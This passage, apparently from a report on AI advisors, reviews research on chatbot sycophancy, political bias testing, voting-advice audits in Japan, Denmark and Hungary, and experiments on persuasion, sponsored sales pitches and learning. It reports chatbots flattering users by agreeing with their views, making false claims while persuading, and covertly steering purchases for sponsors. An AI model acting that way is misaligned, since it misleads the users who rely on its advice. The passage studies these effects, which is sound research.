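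Now suppose the chatbot is right and the valuer wants clients to overpay. The figures in the table stay the same, but the house is worth only $400,000. When half the clients check, those who do cut their error from $120,000 to $60,000. When all of them check, the valuer offsets the chatbot completely and every client is wrong by $100,000. A second opinion therefore protects clients less when the first advisor can count on them getting one.

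This result requires that clients never suspect the valuer of adjusting the figure, and that the valuer can predict the chatbot's answer. An independent expert's opinion would be harder to offset if the valuer couldn't predict it.

### Advice that follows the user's own opinion

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The direction of the bias therefore varies between users, so no fixed correction removes it. Sycophancy can also replace the advisor's information with the user's own opinion, rather than just shifting that information.

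Suppose the minister tells a chatbot that the reform looks better. The chatbot has evidence that is right 75% of the time, whether or not the reform is better, but 60% of the time it ignores this evidence and agrees. (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that suggest a rough rate of 50% to 70% for leading models.) If the minister knows about this habit, agreement should raise their confidence in the reform from 70% to only 75%, compared with 87.5% if the chatbot were honest. Disagreement should lower their confidence to 44%, just as it would from an honest chatbot, but the minister hears it only 16% of the time instead of 40%.

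The minister is right 72% of the time when following the chatbot, compared with 75% with an honest chatbot and 70% with none. The chatbot is much less useful than the enthusiast, who also leaned towards the minister's view, because the chatbot discards evidence it has. Knowing about the sycophancy keeps the minister from becoming overconfident, but it can't recover the discarded evidence.

The damage can grow over a long conversation. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze a user who repeatedly states a hypothesis, choosing each one with a probability equal to their confidence in it. The chatbot replies with evidence that would be typical if that hypothesis were true, and the user treats it as ordinary evidence about the world.

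Suppose a user starts out 70% sure that the reform is better, and the evidence is right 75% of the time. The first reply supports the reform with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. If it does, the user's confidence rises to 87.5%; otherwise it falls to 44%. The probability-weighted average is still 70%, whether or not the reform is better. Further replies leave this average unchanged but push each user towards certainty. Eventually, regardless of whether the reform is better, 70% of such users become sure that it is and 30% become sure that it isn't.

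The replies alone would not reveal the problem, because they follow the same pattern that honest evidence would if the user's beliefs were true. The only clue is that the evidence keeps matching what the user has just said.

### Would it help to warn users or ban false statements?

Chandra and colleagues tested both remedies in simulations. A user starts out thinking two answers to a question are equally likely, then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot sees two pieces of weak evidence. In an impartial reply, the chatbot passes on one of them at random, while in a sycophantic reply it says whatever would best support the user's opinion. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

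When the chatbot could invent evidence, users who didn't suspect sycophancy became certain of the wrong answer more often once 10% of its replies were sycophantic. When all of its replies were sycophantic, half of these users did. Forbidding the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because it could still choose which true fact to mention.

Warning users helped more. Warned users knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimated from its behavior how often it did so. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, users could spot the sycophancy and stop listening. Combining the two remedies didn't remove the effect either. Warned users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that chose among true facts than to one that made things up,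 probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

The risk to informed users is limited, however. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about once in 99 conversations, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they thought possible. On the same average, talking to the chatbot can't make their decisions worse. Chandra and colleagues' simulations therefore show that a warning leaves some users certain of something false, which could matter a great deal with a billion users, but not that informed users would be better off without the chatbot.

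### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

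| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often, and most of those who didn't find it at least had reason to doubt their guess. In the random group, 16% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable.

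Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more encouraging result in a larger experiment. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating taxes and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

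The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. A narrower gap doesn't prove that people decided better, but the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

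With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. The added sycophancy had canceled the convergence but hadn't driven people further apart. Even the ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than most of the other models tested. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of them favored the user's side, but about three quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot.

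Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and allow for it. In their model, the chatbot slants its evidence but doesn't discard it, so users who know the usual slant can recover the evidence, as they could correct the biased thermometer. Only unexpected sycophancy distorts their choices. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, although they may differ from less frequent users in other ways.

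Whether advice helps depends on the alternative, as it did with the Oregon brokers, so the two experiments are easier to reconcile than they look. Batista and Griffiths compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral source of examples and had no group that worked alone, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no advice. The ordinary chatbot in the larger experiment also gave people some reasons to reconsider, since more than a third of its arguments went against the participant's leaning. In the number puzzle, by contrast, people learned almost nothing new from examples chosen to fit their guess.

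Sycophancy may do more harm in decisions that involve people's identity or relationships. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Cheng and others in which people talked to an AI system about a past conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic system were less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to one designed to avoid sycophancy. But the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic system made people less willing than they would have been without any AI.

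## What do tests of bias in AI advisors measure?

Users who know how a chatbot leans can correct for it, but few could work out the lean from their own conversations. Developers, academics and journalists therefore test chatbots by sending them many questions and scoring the answers. The measured bias is the lean they find in those answers, without involving any users. Testers have to decide what an unbiased answer would look like, and they disagree about that.

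### Questionnaires

The simplest test gives an AI model a political questionnaire written for people. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release, describes one such test from early 2026. Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues had several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, respond to statements from Danish "candidate tests", quizzes that match voters with politicians. They placed each model on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Every model was at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats.

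Such results can depend heavily on how testers ask the question. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, such as whether Türkiye or Greece is in the right over the Aegean islands. They then added an argument for the other side, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question or translated it. The model's stance stayed the same through all of these changes in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

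Translation had the largest effect. When the countries in a dispute had different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the question was in, so the same model may favor Greece when a Greek user asks and Turkey when a Turkish user asks. Some questions also ended with a choice of two answers, such as "[Turkey, Greece]", which leaves little room for a neutral reply. Someone who asked about the islands in an ordinary conversation might get a more balanced answer.

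### Paired prompts

A second kind of test compares how a model treats requests from opposite sides. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), one prompt in a pair might ask about Democratic healthcare policies and the other about Republican ones. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering tasks such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the models tested, graded the answers. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported, so three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

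Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic scored refusals and mentions of opposing views separately.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs that both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But graders that agree can still be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave a passing grade to a pair in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude gave the same pair a failing grade. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

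OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the strongly conservative one says that the country is being invaded. There are about 500 questions on 100 topics. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (unbiased) to 1 for five faults:

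- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o's worst score was 0.107 and o3's was 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero.

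OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. It could still mean up to 100,000 such answers in every billion.

Both companies graded their own products with their own models, mainly on American politics. In May 2026, Forum AI, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an outside test called *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *NewsBench* put 3,135 questions about politics and current events to four models with web search. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals wrote the grading standards, and the researchers then calibrated AI graders to apply them.

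| Model | Answers judged neutral | Lean of the answers that failed | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each one right | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each one right | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each one right | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each one left | 57.1% |

The third column leaves out failures with no clear direction.

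A month later, the Washington Post got very different results when it asked leading models more than two dozen political questions and recorded which side's arguments they used (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). ChatGPT's model used only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini gave both sides in over 90% of its answers. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), identifies the ChatGPT model as GPT-5.5, which NewsBench had rated neutral three times in four.

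The two tests used different questions and standards. The Post's method would count a neutral answer to a factual question as a lean if it happened to support one side. Their results can differ even in direction. Grok leaned right on NewsBench but used left-leaning arguments more often in the Post's test, although the two tests may have used different versions of Grok.

### Users' ratings

The Post took its questions from research by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who measured slant in 2025 by having users evaluate models' answers. This method lets users, rather than the developer or a panel of experts, decide what counts as slanted, but the result depends on who does the rating.

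Suppose an answer sits at 0 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and people judge slant relative to their own position. Raters at −0.5 will think the answer leans right by 0.5, and raters at 0.5 will think it leans left by 0.5. If 60% of the raters are at −0.5 and the rest are at 0.5, the average rating will be 0.1 to the right, and if those shares are swapped, it will be 0.1 to the left. Wilde and colleagues object that neither opinion polls nor ratings by non-experts are a validated standard for judging news.

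### Audits of voting advice

Some researchers pose as voters and see which party a chatbot recommends. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) audited five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI this way in the last week of the campaign for Japan's February 2026 general election. Each of the 36,300 requests gave the voter's sex and region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Most also gave a left- or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. The model then had to search the web and name one of 11 parties.

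When voters gave no opinion, three of the models recommended the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41% to 50% of the time, and the other two mostly refused to choose. No model recommended the Communist Party more than 7.3% of the time. But the models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely, depending on the model, to recommend the Communists to a voter who wanted to keep Japan's pacifist constitution unchanged. Support for amending the constitution raised the LDP's share of recommendations by 50 to 68 points.

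The voters' opinions don't explain why the models chose the Communists over other left-wing parties. On every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same one. When voters wanted closer relations with China, GPT-5 Mini became 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists. But the Communists had told a newspaper that they neither agreed nor disagreed with that policy, while two other parties had clearly agreed with it.

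Miyazaki and Hall suggest that the cause is partly what the models could read. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers, while the Communist Party's website is open and includes its own daily paper, *Akahata*. Party websites were the main kind of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. Models also sometimes classified party pages as news media, which is understandable for *Akahata* because it looks like any other news site. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), adds a recommendation that election commissions publish the parties' positions in a form that AI systems can read.

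Other results from the same study suggest that search is only part of the explanation. The two versions of Grok cited mostly national newspapers, yet they had the largest swings to the Communists on the constitution. After the election, the researchers repeated the test with and without web search. The swing was much weaker without search in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok. Search also made little difference in newer models. The table shows how much a left-leaning opinion raised the chance of a Communist recommendation, in percentage points, based on 100 voter profiles per model in each condition.

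| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

The party's open website may also have influenced the models through their training data, which this comparison can't rule out.

The Danish researchers also audited the models, using fictitious voters based on real candidates' answers to the quiz. Models disproportionately often recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. The models' own left-of-centre answers to the questionnaire would therefore have predicted their advice poorly. Some models never ranked the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats first.

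An audit in Hungary measured accuracy as well as political lean. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, by Simon, describes how the campaign group Liberties created five imaginary voters, each with opinions copied from one party's positions, so that each had a correct match. The group tested each voter ten times with each of two kinds of question on both ChatGPT and Gemini, for a total of 200 requests. Both systems often named the wrong party and gave different answers to identical requests. They usually matched Fidesz voters to the right party, but often matched voters for Tisza, which went on to win the election, to other parties. They also gave substantive advice after saying that they couldn't tell people how to vote.

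### Unbiased compared with what?

A test can show that one system leans further left than another, but the tester needs a baseline to show which of them is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues' definition of slant has the same limit.

Suppose most economists think that a cap on rents would reduce the supply of housing, while most voters want the cap. A chatbot that stresses the economists' warning agrees with the experts but is biased compared with the median voter. A chatbot that argues both sides equally well would pass Anthropic's test, but it might make the evidence look more evenly divided than it is. Using the facts as the baseline settles only part of the question, because people who agree about the effect on supply could still disagree about how much to protect existing tenants.

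The baseline also varies by country. A model that gives the same answers everywhere might be close to the median voter in Denmark and well to the left of the median voter in the United States.

In a 2025 paper, Jillian Fisher and others argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Any answer includes some facts and leaves others out, and refusing to answer isn't neutral either. In the Japanese audit, GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party to 16% of voters with left-leaning opinions and 21% of those with right-leaning ones. It refused over 37% of voters who wanted tighter immigration rules.

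Fisher also worked on NewsBench, which assesses "approximate neutrality" using different rules for different kinds of question. Under these rules, a chatbot should carry out a request to argue one side, correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and balance its answer when the question is about values. Experts applied the rules fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that people can use an approximate standard even if perfect neutrality is impossible. It doesn't show that the standard is right, and Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree with it. Outsiders can't fully check the standard because the complete rules are proprietary.

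Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, objects to treating a left-wing lean as a fault. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff argues that being harmless in practice means avoiding prejudice and exclusion, which is a progressive priority, while developers' guidelines leave out values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Being honest means contradicting false claims about subjects such as climate change and vaccines, and these claims are more common on the far right. Hagendorff cites research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean further left, and concludes that developers could remove the lean only by making models less honest or more harmful.

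The argument from honesty is strongest where the evidence settles the matter. It hardly applies to disputes over values, where a model can describe both sides without saying anything false. The NewsBench results don't show a simple link between accuracy and lean. Claude and GPT-5.5 leaned left to a similar degree when they failed the neutrality test, but 59% of Claude's answers were free of false claims, compared with 91% of GPT-5.5's. Gemini was more accurate than Claude and leaned left less. Four models are too few to establish how accuracy and lean are related, but they show that models from companies that all do alignment training can lean by very different amounts.

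The argument from harmlessness depends on which harms and values a developer chooses to include. If the guidelines also mentioned loyalty and tradition, the lean might be smaller. If so, the lean comes from the developer's choices, and people can reasonably ask for it to be measured.

### What governments require

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. The memo doesn't set a pass mark or name a baseline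 for these tests. A seller who refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

The neutrality rule forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It therefore allows a disclosed bias, which users could correct for by discounting the advice. Whether a developer has broken the rule also depends on its intentions, which a test of a model's answers can't establish. The Japanese models' preference for the Communists would look suspicious in a test, but three companies are unlikely to have planned it.

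The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, made its own AI contract clause mandatory from October 19, 2026. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Software companies had argued that a stricter rule was unworkable because language models' answers are probabilistic.

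The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. EPIC, a privacy group, had warned that undefined standards in an earlier draft would let an administration put political pressure on developers. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20, with template contract language that its departments can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

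These rules cover only what the government buys. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about political bias in chatbots sold to the public, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to democratic processes, but it has no specific rules for voting advice, as Simon explains. Brazil has banned chatbots from giving such advice.

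### What a bias score leaves out

Tests of answers are quick and cheap. Miyazaki and Hall could usually send a model its 1,100 daily requests in two or three hours. Developers can run the same test before releasing a model and after each change. Anthropic has reported results for each of its models since February 2025. Every model gets the same prompts, so differences in the answers must come from the system and the sources it can reach, not from its users. Testers can sometimes identify the component responsible. For example, letting Grok search posts on X as well as the web moved about 2% of its recommendations in Japan to a small left-wing party.

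But a low bias score doesn't mean that the advice is informative. Suppose five parties have equal support and each voter has one best match. A chatbot that picks a party at random will recommend each one 20% of the time, so it favors none, but it is right for only 20% of voters. A second chatbot recommends the right party to everyone except half of party E's supporters, whom it sends to party A. It is clearly biased, recommending A 30% of the time and E only 10%, yet it is right for 90% of voters. An audit that counted only recommendations would rank the first chatbot higher. Liberties could detect the difference because its imaginary voters had correct answers, which real political questions often lack.

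The score also doesn't measure how people use the advice. A Japanese voter who knew that chatbots overrate the Communists could take the recommendation as a sign to look at several left-wing parties, while another voter might follow it and vote Communist. The audit would record the same bias in both cases because the chatbot gave the same answer.

A test of answers also can't show what the voter would have done without the chatbot. Japan's prime minister called the election only four days before the campaign began, and the parties published their manifestos days before the vote. Some voters might otherwise have used a newspaper's matching quiz, which would probably have served them better than the chatbots. Others might have picked a familiar name from the eleven on the list, and for them even a biased recommendation could have led to a party closer to their views.

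## What do AI advisors do to people's decisions?

Finding that a chatbot favors one party doesn't show what its users go on to believe or do. To find out, researchers assign people at random to different chatbots, or to some other source, and compare them afterwards. They can look for persuasion, where people move towards the advisor's position; learning, where their beliefs become more accurate; and benefit, where they decide better, or end up better off, than they would have otherwise. A chatbot can persuade people of something false, and people can learn facts that don't improve any decision, so evidence of one effect isn't evidence of another. Most of the experiments so far measure persuasion.

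### Chatbots that argue about politics

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after asking the chatbot about them. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

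The partisan chatbots influenced people's budget choices even against their own party's usual priorities. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot took 6.6 points away from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education. All four shifts differed clearly from those of people who talked to the neutral chatbot.

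About half of the people who used a partisan chatbot recognized that it was biased, but it seemed to influence them as much as it did the others. That group had only about 100 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. The bias may also have been hard to correct for, because the partisan chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but stressed different aspects of the problem. The conservative chatbot, for example, talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices. Someone who notices this still doesn't know what a neutral chatbot would have stressed.

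The experiment compares slanted chatbots with a neutral one, not with having no chatbot. On topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral chatbot moved Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The budget task also had no correct answer, so the results can't show whether anyone decided better or worse.

Much larger experiments appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* paper, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a position out of 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group had no such conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised agreement by nearly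 12 points. For an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. It raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the user added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the user most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9.

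The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Where their methods made the models more persuasive, the claims also became less accurate. David Rand, an author of both December papers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. A likelier explanation is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer who trains a chatbot only to persuade can make it less truthful without meaning to.

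*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Brief chats with AI chatbots moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less. The chatbots made some false claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots did so especially when arguing for right-wing positions. The chats influenced participants even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but voters outside an experiment might not read a chatbot's arguments at all.

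*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than even the experts.

### Chatbots that sell things

Persuasion is also valuable to advertisers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that AI systems are expensive to run and that by April 2026 major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in their assistants, although some had earlier called advertising in chats a "last resort". It cites estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research products and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

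In their own experiments, 2,012 people who often read e-books chose one to receive from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The last column of the table shows the share of books participants named as promoted that really were promoted, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

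| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First among the chatbot's suggestions, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

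People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting the sponsored books first, on a search page or in a chat, made little difference to people's choices, but the chatbot's own sales talk changed them. An assistant that shows advertisements beside a neutral answer may therefore influence its users much less than one that works the sponsor's product into its advice.

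The labels didn't help much, even though they showed participants exactly which books the chatbot was promoting and so which way to correct. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective but harder to detect, and the resulting 40.7% was still about twice the share that random choice would produce.

These results don't show that the chatbots harmed anyone. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest. Participants could also trade their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no clear difference between groups. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had heard the sales talk. Some people evidently felt misled, but most of those who had kept their book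 still wanted it. Real sponsors are more likely to cause harm, because the products with the largest promotion budgets may be the overpriced ones.

The effect of shopping advice is harder to measure outside an experiment. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) warns that researchers who see a recommendation in a chat still don't know whether the user bought anything.

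### When a warning makes people worse informed

Warning people about an advisor's bias protects them when the advice is wrong, but can keep them from learning something when it is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that each job an immigrant takes means one less for a US citizen. Participants exchanged three messages with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

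Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT might be biased against their party. Republicans read about left-leaning training data and Democrats about right-leaning data. A stronger version of this warning added true but selective facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had donated to President Trump's inaugural fund. Other participants read a general warning that AI systems may be biased, and a control group read nothing.

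In the control group, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Without a warning, 34% of people completely changed their minds, compared with 22% with the stronger warning. The general warning had no detectable effect.

By those figures, the partisan warning left about 12 more people in every 100 with a belief the chatbot would otherwise have corrected. If the chatbot had argued for a falsehood and the warning had weakened its influence by the same amount, the warning would have kept about 12 in every 100 from believing it. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, such a warning helps only when the chatbot misleads people more often than it corrects them.

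People couldn't tell from the warning which of these situations they were in. Republicans and Democrats read opposite warnings about the same chatbot, which gave both groups the same kind of truthful argument. Those who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more instead of ignoring the chatbot, perhaps because the warning made the conversation feel like a dispute with the other party. The result also depends on accepting the economists' consensus as the truth, which is easier for a claim about jobs than for one about how a government should manage its budget.

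Discouragingly, a partisan warning weakened honest advice, while labels identifying the sponsored books in the shopping experiment barely weakened a sales pitch. The subjects are too different for a close comparison, but a warning's effect seems to depend more on whether it provokes people than on whether the advice deserves suspicion. To work out how far to trust a chatbot, as in Dworczak and Smolin's model, a user would need to know how often it is wrong about the subject at hand, and none of these warnings gave that information.

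### Do people learn from chatbots?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their vote.

Institute researchers then tested what people learn this way. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant researched two of the four topics with either an internet search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, all now old), then rated the statements again.

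Researching a topic made people believe true statements about it more and false ones less, compared with topics they hadn't researched. The gains were almost identical for chatbots and search engines, but chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. In its own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the institute concludes that fears about chatbots' effect on elections may be somewhat exaggerated. It adds that the trials covered one country, a few models and short sessions.

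Participants who researched a topic with a chatbot came to agree more with progressive statements about it, and so did participants who used a search engine, by about the same amount. Without the search group for comparison, the shift might have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbots' left-leaning answers.

In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made people less accurate on average than the ordinary GPT-4o did. A chatbot that argues for a random side will push some users towards the truth and others away from it, and these effects can cancel out in an average. The result is therefore consistent with the evidence that chatbots can persuade, and it can't rule out that a chatbot always arguing for the wrong side would mislead people.

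In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey asked nationally representative samples of Americans about crime rates and vaccine safety after they had used ChatGPT, used Google or had no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, and in most respects about as much as Google users. A chatbot can therefore help people learn more if they would otherwise look nothing up, but it mostly just saves time for those who would have searched anyway.

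Learning is harder when the chatbot isn't very good at the task. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate how much of each of 30 news articles a person had written, with the rest written by an old model, GPT-2. After making a first estimate, each student saw one from either GPT-4 or a fellow student and could revise their own. The researchers scored each estimate by how close it was to the truth, so an estimate 30 percentage points off scored 70%.

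| Source of advice | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy of the advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| Another student | 71.3% | 71.9% | 72.7% |

Students relied more on GPT-4 than on each other, although its estimates were barely better. (Answering "50%" every time would have scored about 60%.) In both groups, the final estimates were slightly more accurate than either the students' first estimates or the advice, probably because some of the errors canceled out when the students combined the two. Even a mediocre advisor can help if its mistakes differ from the user's. But the improvement depended on the quality of the advice, and the same trust in GPT-4 would have hurt the students if it had been much worse than they expected. The test also didn't measure whether people could spot lies, since humans and AIs can both write true or false articles.

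### Do people decide better?

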